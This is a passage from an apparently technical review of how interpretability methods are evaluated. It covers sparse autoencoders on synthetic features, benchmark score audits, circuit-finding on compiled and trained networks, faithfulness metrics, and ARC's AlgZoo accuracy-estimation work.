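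Part of this gap may still come from the measure, since features that no latent tracks lower the average in one study but are excluded from it in the other. Training is another likely cause, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings to suit the synthetic data and trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka with an extra term that revives inactive latents. Their main comparison also left out TopK, which clearly performed best in the other study.

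TopK's lead does not hold in every setting. Choi and colleagues compared it with the older ReLU version on equally common features, and TopK's strict limit on active latents gave it no advantage. With 3,072 features, the average similarity was 0.98 for both. With 12,288, it fell to 0.18 for TopK and 0.37 for ReLU. ConSDL's results on the same data were nearly perfect, so the failures were due to the SAEs, not to missing information.

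Choi and colleagues also traced part of the error to the encoder. They kept the directions that a ReLU SAE had learned for 3,072 features and recalculated the latents by optimisation for each data point. This raised the correlation between the latents and the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. When the directions were wrong, recalculating the latents barely helped.

### Testing the scores

The indirect scores that Chanin audited come from SAEBench, a suite for comparing SAEs on real models. Three of them can be tried on synthetic features. Sparse probing tries to detect a concept from the $k$ most informative latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the $N$ latents most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the model can still recognise the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on misleading data,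 such as data where all doctors are men. It switches off the $N$ latents most closely linked to the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin built synthetic versions of these tests and checked whether they ranked the 35 trained SAEs in the same order as MCC and F1. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed. An SAE with 4,096 latents should "track" the 4,096 most common features. The tests on untracked features are controls, on which a good score should be unrelated to quality. "Low", "middle" and "high" stand for $k$ = 1, 4 and 16 in sparse probing and $N$ = 10, 100 and 500 in the other two tests.

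| Test | MCC, low | MCC, middle | MCC, high | F1, low | F1, middle | F1, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one tracked feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combined tracked features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Probing, one untracked feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| TPP, tracked features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
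| TPP, untracked features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| SCR, tracked features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 | 0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |

TPP and SCR fail as measures of SAE quality. At its standard setting of $N = 10$, TPP is uncorrelated with MCC and negatively correlated with F1, and it follows quality more closely on the untracked features than on the tracked ones. SCR looks acceptable at $N = 10$ but favours worse SAEs at $N = 500$. Even at $N = 10$, it ranked the SAE that Chanin built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

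Sparse probing does better, although Chanin's criterion is lenient. A score passes if it tracks either MCC or F1, and probing for a single feature with 16 latents correlates negatively with F1. This 16-latent version also gives almost every trained SAE an accuracy above 0.99, so it barely separates good SAEs from excellent ones.

Evidence from a real model supports the verdict on TPP and SCR. Both scores at $N = 500$ fell as SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2B, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. SCR's behavior on other synthetic data is less certain. Its correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of SynthSAEBench, but Chanin trained only five SAEs for most of these variants.

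Another of Chanin's checks helps explain why a random decoder did so little harm to concept detection. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so each latent had the wrong one. The sparse probing score fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for automatic descriptions stayed at 0.790. Neither score uses the decoder, so neither measures whether the decoder's directions are right. The score on RAVEL, the editing test Korznikov and colleagues used, does depend on the decoder, and it fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

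Synthetic features can't settle whether RAVEL or the automatic descriptions follow true quality, because both need concepts expressed in real language.

### From synthetic features to real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs that fail even when every feature is a linear direction have "little hope on real LLMs". This applies Recht's argument about linear control problems to interpretability. The argument is conclusive only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one, and nobody knows whether that is true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that they don't know how many features a language model has, or how strongly they overlap and correlate. They chose the amount of overlap they would expect if Gemma-2-2B had a billion features. The real problem may be easier in this respect if the model has far fewer features, or in a larger model with more dimensions. This objection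 applies even more to the 100-dimensional test, whose features overlap more than twice as much.

Real features may also not be linear directions. A network might, for example, arrange the days of the week around a circle, which an SAE could represent only by dividing it among several latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this risk, which weakens the evidence from a passed test more than the evidence from a failed one. An SAE could recover every synthetic direction and still describe the circle badly, whereas crowding many features into few dimensions should cause trouble whatever their shape. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the limiting factor is the SAEs and not the linear hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs can fail when the hypothesis is true, but in a real model the hypothesis could also be false.

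The synthetic results agree with several findings from real models. On SAEBench, too, Matryoshka SAEs score well despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but scores poorly, and simple classifiers trained on labels beat SAEs. This agreement supports using SynthSAEBench, although SAEBench includes the two scores that failed Chanin's audit. Korznikov and colleagues, however, call TopK's success an artefact of their simple data, because partly random TopK SAEs remained competitive on Gemma-2-2B. But they also argue that doing well on the scores used in that comparison doesn't show that an SAE has found real features, so the scores are poor evidence that TopK's advantage disappeared.

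One synthetic finding has carried over to hundreds of real cases. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents that are never active and so waste capacity. They traced many of these to activations whose average is far from zero. A latent whose encoder direction points away from the average receives a negative input from every data point. In a TopK SAE, latents that point only slightly towards the average also lose out to those that point more directly at it. If $\gamma$ is the size of the average relative to the variation around it, the share of dead latents in a TopK SAE before training is approximately

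$$\Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 data points, and $t_k$ depends on the share of latents that can be active. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, $t_k$ is about 2.42, so the formula gives 84% for $\gamma = 3$ and 98% for $\gamma = 15$.

The formula held on synthetic data, and $\gamma$ then predicted the ranking of dead-latent rates across 454 combinations of real models and layers, with a correlation of 0.89. Subtracting the average before training reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Simon and colleagues could check their prediction on real models because both $\gamma$ and the number of dead latents can be measured there.

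Researchers can't measure feature recovery in a real model, so they have to rely on a proxy, such as consistency between training runs. In the synthetic settings of Choi and colleagues, SAEs that learned similar directions from different random starts had usually found the true ones, and the correlation between consistency and recovery was 0.90. ConSDL was also more consistent than six kinds of SAE on real vision and language models. These results are encouraging, but two runs can agree on wrong directions if the method is systematically biased, for example toward common features.

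## Circuit-finding methods tested on networks with a known mechanism

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the concepts a network represents. They use circuit-finding methods to look for the parts of a network that carry out a particular task and to try to explain how those parts do it. To test a circuit-finding method, they need a network whose workings are already known.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulator reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours.

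Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, but these transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although these had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall.

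Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure but did not come close to explaining how the chip processes information. They had no numerical score for understanding, so they based this conclusion on their own comparison of the results with what engineers know. They also acknowledged that isolating a single function would have made the lesions more informative, because each game uses many. Researchers studying circuits in neural networks avoid both problems by examining one narrow task at a time and using methods that produce a list of parts, which they can check against the correct list.

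### Compiling a program into weights

In a transformer, the type of network behind language models, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and blocks called MLPs compute new values at each position. Every component reads from a shared set of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to that stream. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task.

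Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. It has three lines:

1. Mark each position with 1 if its letter is x, and with 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

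| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first turns the program into a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates the operations separately. The first line becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table, and the other two become an attention head. The head uses the marks, so Tracr places it in a later layer than the MLP. Next, Tracr gives every variable its own place in the residual stream, which has 14 numbers per position: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the result.

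Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices. An attention head gives each position a weight proportional to the exponential of a score. Tracr sets the score to 100 for selected positions and 0 for the others, so an unselected position gets less than $10^{-43}$ times the weight of a selected one. The head therefore averages the values at the selected positions almost exactly. The finished network has two layers, but the first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing, so a circuit-finding method should report only the first MLP and the second attention head.

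The main objection to such tests is that compiled networks differ from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimension, so a person can read the variables directly from the residual stream. A method might succeed only because of this simple structure. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models a "minimum bar". They add that some methods might rely on properties that only trained models have, in which case failure would not be conclusive either.

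Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. It seemed to encode the target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position. The compressed network was more like a trained one, but they no longer knew its exact mechanism.

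### Training a network to follow a program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trained networks by gradient descent to follow a known program. The training used interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the one it would have for another input. Suppose the letter-counting program runs on "xacx", but with the marks from "axxa", which are 0, 1, 1, 0. Its output changes to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The experimenter assigns one of the network's MLPs to the marks and replaces that MLP's output on "xacx" with its output on "axxa". Training penalises the network unless its output changes in the same way as the program's.

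Under this method, components with no assigned role can still affect the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that these components often did. To prevent this, they added a second penalty, which applies if swapping the values of an unassigned component makes the output wrong. They trained their main networks until both kinds of swap had the intended effect on every validation example. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 follow Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna".

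The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. They also resemble ordinary networks more closely than Tracr's networks do in how their accuracy changes when components are removed. But they are very small, and each runs only one algorithm. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them because the networks contain too few features.

The tests compared several ways of searching for circuits. ACDC tries removing one connection at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every removal at once by multiplying the change in each connection's signal by the slope of the output with respect to that signal. EAP-IG, a variant, averages the slope over several intermediate points, since the slope at a single point can be misleading. Subnetwork probing learns an on/off switch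 for each component or, in its edge version, each connection.

Gupta and colleagues scored the methods on how well they separated the known circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. The edge version of subnetwork probing came a close third, and plain EAP did poorly. Earlier tests, which mostly used circuits that researchers worked out by hand, had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

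However, part of this ranking may come from how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because of the demanding training, and suggested that this was one reason EAP and subnetwork probing did badly. They also claim that a method that fails on InterpBench will fail on the best language models. This claim is too strong, at least for methods that rely on gradients, because ordinary networks may not have such small gradients.

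### Faithfulness and ablation

Nobody has a complete list of the right connections for a task in an ordinary language model, so researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness. They replace, or "ablate", the signals from everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches that of the whole model. Common replacements are the signal from another input (resampling), the average over many inputs (mean ablation), and zeros (zero ablation).

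*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the choice of ablation method can change which circuit is correct, even in a compiled network. In the letter-counting network, the attention head receives the marks from the MLP and the position numbers directly from the input. The third position is number 3 in every text, so resampling the direct connection leaves the position numbers intact. The circuit then needs only the connections from input to MLP, from MLP to head and from head to output. Zero ablation erases the position numbers, so the head can no longer tell which letters came earlier, and the circuit must also include the direct connection.

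An earlier evaluation used resampling to search for circuits but scored the results against the correct circuit for zero ablation, so the search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored the results against the correct circuit for resampling, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

In a trained model, the choice of ablation method can change a circuit's score greatly. Researchers had identified a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues varied the values that replaced the ablated activations, the positions they ablated, and whether they ablated whole components or single connections. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the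 whole model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favored the wrong name.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem with another shortcut. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search did not select. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Their software reports several checks instead of a single score.

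### Faithfulness can favour the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits scores higher on faithfulness. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks already studied in language models: IOI, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and completing acronyms. For each task, they made candidate circuits by taking the known or published circuit and replacing between one component and 75% of its components with components from outside the circuit. Every candidate was the same size as the original, so no circuit could score higher just by being larger.

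They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's probabilities for the possible answers matched the full model's on 100 prompts. To decide which circuit was really better, they took 100 new prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, always using resampling. (For the year task, they counted valid answers instead.) They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on this second measure. The table gives the range across tasks for pairs of altered circuits, followed by the typical loss from choosing the wrong one:

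| Replacement used for faithfulness | Misranked, InterpBench | Misranked, language models | Median loss, InterpBench | Median loss, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.7–16.3% | 4.4–7.8% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Mean | 1.1–21.6% | 6.2–24.7% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Zero | 8.4–70.2% | 18.6–53.4% | 13.7 points | 14.1 points |

Most of the errors under resampling were small. One percentage point is one prompt in 100, so some of these errors may be due to the choice of prompts. But about 12% of the misranked pairs in language models and 24% of those on InterpBench involved a loss of at least five points. Two common alternative measures of faithfulness did worse than the main score, with average error rates under resampling of 5–6% across all 14 tasks, compared with 3.7%.

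The high error rates under zero ablation arise partly because Geng and colleagues defined the better circuit by its behaviour under resampling. The two measures use the same replacement only in the first row of the table. Miller and colleagues' example shows that two replacements can require different circuits without either being wrong.

The known mechanisms in InterpBench provide some independent evidence. On one task, zero ablation misranked about 72% of the pairs of known and altered circuits, with an average loss of 61 points. A loss that large is hard to explain as a difference in definitions. However, Gupta and colleagues had trained these networks with interchange interventions, and found that zero ablation made components outside the known circuits matter. They warned that the circuits might be "not entirely true". The known circuits in InterpBench are therefore most reliable for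 testing methods that use the same kind of replacement as the training did.

Geng and colleagues next tested circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the edge version of subnetwork probing. They ran each method 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. On the four language-model tasks, faithfulness under resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs from subnetwork probing and 24.4% from EAP-IG, with the other two methods in between. These rates are higher than for the altered circuits, probably because circuits from the same method are often close in quality and so harder to rank. The average loss was only one or two points.

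Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the artificial signals that ablation feeds into a circuit. One circuit may perform better with those signals than another even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less well. To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs for which the error appeared on both sets of prompts, and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

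The experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the original errors. The search could try up to 50 sets of connections per pair, and the same search might also overturn many correct rankings. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute by itself.

Scoring circuits by how often they agree with the full model measures their behaviour and doesn't test whether they are the true mechanism. On one InterpBench task, the known circuit, which Gupta and colleagues had trained the network to use, agreed with the full model on 97.8% of answers, while the circuits found by EAP-IG agreed on 100%. By this standard, all of the EAP-IG circuits are better than the known one.

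### Networks with more than one valid explanation

A network may also have several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this identifiability problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both. It could also check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output true if either check succeeds.

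Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interchange interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

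As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations (interpreted circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Large language models are much bigger but also perform many more tasks, so these results don't show how ambiguous their circuits are.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. They searched for one circuit for IOI and then for a second, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit produced the correct name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

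Removing the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit remained, so the two are not simply spare copies of each other. The search had explicitly rewarded circuits whose removal did this kind of damage. The task is also easy for a circuit to perform, since Chen and colleagues found one with just three connections. When a test is this easy to pass, a search among more than 32,000 connections may find many combinations that work alone, including some the model does not normally rely on.

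Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that required copying a word from earlier in the text. The circuits varied with how common the words were. But connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules, and the tests correctly detected the difference.

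On other tasks the variation seems to matter. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another. The method of comparison can also affect the conclusion. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) examined networks trained to choose steps in simple logical proofs. Two networks appeared to share most of their important attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

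Chen and colleagues criticise benchmarks based on Tracr and InterpBench for assuming that a network has only one correct circuit. For these networks, the assumption is fairly safe once the experimenter has fixed the type of ablation. In the letter-counting network, information about the letters can reach the output only through the MLP and the attention head, so every working circuit must contain both. InterpBench's second penalty also discourages alternative routes.

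But this also makes the networks unrepresentative, because a trained network can contain thousands of equally good circuits. The benchmarks test whether a method can find a mechanism when there is only one, so a method that passes might still report one of those circuits as the only explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour may not need a unique explanation. But someone trying to disable a behaviour needs to know about every circuit that can produce it.

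Making compiled weights look more natural would not remove this difference, because the designer would still have built in a single mechanism. Researchers can instead train small networks in the ordinary way on tasks with a known solution, as in the AlgZoo collection, but each network may then solve its task in a way nobody planned.

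## Small trained networks whose task has a known solution

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of small networks trained in the ordinary way on tasks with known solutions. Each has between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The center is a nonprofit that wants to use the internal structure of AI systems to predict how they will behave.

Its researchers treat an explanation of a network as an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from the weights without running the network on examples. (Strictly, they estimate a closely related quantity, the loss that training minimises.) The estimate can be checked against a known answer, because anyone can measure the real accuracy by running the network on many random inputs. But some estimates are nearly worthless, such as guessing 10% for a network that chooses among ten options, so the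 researchers also need a way to score them.

### Two ways to score an explanation

One way to judge a method for estimating a network's accuracy is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. If a network is right with probability $p$, measuring its accuracy on $N$ random inputs gives an average squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. For an accuracy of 95.3% and 1,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points. An AlgZoo network with this accuracy needs about 2,900 multiplications per input, so to match sampling, a deductive method would have to come within 0.7 points using about 3 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

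Sampling is hard to beat on these networks, but it reveals almost nothing about events too rare to appear in the sample. The Alignment Research Center is ultimately concerned with whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) adopts the conjecture that some deductive method, given suitable hints about a network's structure, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

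The other yardstick, surprise accounting, comes from Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise left over} .$$

The worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, that is 256 bits of surprise. Noting that the last gate is an OR adds one bit of explanation. An OR gate outputs "true" three times in four on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits. Another 22 checks show that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. One half is therefore always true, so no surprise remains and the total falls to 23 bits of explanation.

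The center calls a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Selecting one network out of $2^{40}$, for example, takes 40 bits. A network that memorises facts can also meet this standard, since a lookup table is an acceptable explanation if nothing shorter exists.

### A network with ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks that the center has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. With two numbers, $x$ and then $y$, that is the position of the smaller. The smallest network has two hidden units, whose values $h$ it updates after each number:

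$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh} h + W^{hi} \times \text{number}\right), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh} h .$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, $h$ starts at zero, and the position with the higher score is the answer.

The researchers also built a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is +1 or −1. If $u$ and $v$ are the values of its two hidden units, each new number changes them to

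$$u_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{number} - u + v), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v - \text{number}) .$$

The score is $u - v$ for the first position and $v - u$ for the second.

After the network reads the first number, $x$, one hidden unit holds $x$ if it is positive and the other holds $-x$ if $x$ is negative. After it reads the second number, $y$, the units hold the positive parts of $y - x$ and $x - y$. The scores are therefore $y - x$ for the first position and $x - y$ for the second, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

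The trained network's weights have the same pattern of signs but less regular sizes, and the network makes about one error in 13,000. This error rate can be explained by how the second score minus the first depends on $x$ and $y$. Each hidden unit is either on or off, which divides the plane of possible $(x, y)$ pairs into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference is $ax - by$ for some positive $a$ and $b$.

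In four wedges, only one unit is on at the end. Each of these lies entirely on one side of the line $x = y$, and comparing $a$ with $b$ is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly there. Both units are on in the other two wedges, which contain the line $x = y$. A perfect network would have $a = b$ in these wedges, but the trained one is off by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. This tilts its dividing line slightly away from $x = y$, and it answers wrongly in the slivers between the two lines. The slivers have a combined angle of about 1/2,048 radians. The inputs are Gaussian, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the predicted error rate is

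$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000} .$$

This is very close to the measured rate and takes only a few operations to compute. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

The researchers counted the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each entry of $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
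| Whether $a$ or $b$ is larger in the four wedges with one unit on | 4 |
| $a$ and $b$ equal to one part in $2^{11}$ in the other two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The total could probably be lower. When only one unit is on, the ratio of $a$ to $b$ is the size of a single entry of $W^{hh}$ (once the hidden units are rescaled so that the entries of $W^{hi}$ are ±1). The third row then follows from the second, leaving 36 bits.

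The claim of full understanding is less certain than the predicted error rate. The researchers consider it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits, because it probably had to bring $a$ and $b$ close together, but they didn't measure the number. Training can't have supplied more bits than the weights hold, which is 320 if each weight takes 32 bits.

### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so going through them one by one soon becomes impractical. The 32-parameter network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to handle several regions at once. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" understand the network, although they are less sure than for the smallest one. They also built a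 version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Two of its units together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, one takes on the previous maximum and the other records how far the new number exceeds it:

| Number read | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous maximum | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
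| Increase | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum (largest so far) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A third unit holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Two more do the same but leave out the second or third most recent number. If the number left out was the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. The researchers extended this idea to a hand-built network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. This network is right 99% of the time but needs 22 hidden units.

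This accounts for only five of the trained network's 16 units. Most of the others have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to units in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated units. The researchers therefore have no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. They challenged others to find a method that matches sampling on average across many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, because an estimate for a single network might be right by luck.

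One commenter on the Alignment Research Center post described four of the units as combinations of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, weighted by how long ago the largest appeared. This explained 99.2% of the variance in their activity, though only about 95% for some subsets. Another commenter, Keane, found that removing almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy, and described the network as storing positions in an angle that turns at each step. When someone asked for an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights, Keane began breaking the computation into linear steps. Neither account yet predicts how often the network is right. Later in 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described such estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

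The Alignment Research Center has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates a network's average output by passing an approximate probability distribution through the layers. On networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, this method sometimes matched the precision of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It assumes that the activations are nearly Gaussian, which training can make untrue.

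### Modular addition

AlgZoo's test requires a numerical answer, whereas most research on small trained networks aims to identify the algorithm a network uses. A long dispute over modular addition shows how hard that can be to settle. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, so on a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks trained on this task arranged the numbers in a circle.

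In 2023, Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network added angles. On the clock, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks with a simpler form of attention used another method. They named the first method Clock and the second Pizza. Pizza finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 5 and 9, the midpoint is in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A network can overcome this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Zhong and colleagues also found both methods in a single network.

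In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two methods. They took the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza, grouped the hidden units by circle, and looked at the inputs to each group. In both networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed the filled disc expected from Pizza, not the edge of a circle expected from Clock. A third design, which feeds the two numbers in separately, used four dimensions, and its points formed a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the two shapes as one family.

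*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy that would cover all these networks. If a circle of 66 numbers has only six distinct positions, every sixth number shares a position, and a unit can detect the answer's remainder after division by 6. With 67 numbers, the positions match only approximately, but the unit still narrows down the answer, and several circles together identify it. By the paper's formula, five randomly chosen circles for 59 numbers, or 13 for a million, give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other by a tenth of its own value. In the paper's experiments, the number of circles did grow with the logarithm of the range.

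The direct re-examination is strong evidence against the original contrast between Clock and Pizza. Whether all the networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on the level of description, since McCracken and colleagues define theirs as a template that different circuits can implement. Knowing every correct sum did not settle whether the algorithms were the same, and an accuracy estimate would not necessarily settle it either, because two different mechanisms can have the same accuracy.

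### Comparing internal states with the ideal prediction

For some tasks, theory also specifies what a network should keep track of. An example is text from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between states the reader can't see. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses one with three states. At each step, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then emits the current state's own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time.

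The best possible predictor uses Bayes' rule to update a probability for each state:

| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C | Chance that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 67% |
| A, B | 36% | 59% | 5% | 35% |
| A, A, B | 54% | 42% | 4% | 47% |

The last two rows end in the same letter but require different predictions, so a network that predicts optimally must retain the information that distinguishes them. Each set of three probabilities, called a belief state, is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on this process and found that a linear map could approximately recover these points from the final layer's activations. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks contain the same pattern.

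Regression can also have a known solution. If an experimenter draws the slope of a line from a Gaussian distribution and adds Gaussian noise to the points, the best guess for the slope is $\sum xy \,/\, (\sum x^2 + r)$, where $r$ is the variance of the noise divided by that of the slope. The experimenter can compare a network's prediction with this formula after every point.

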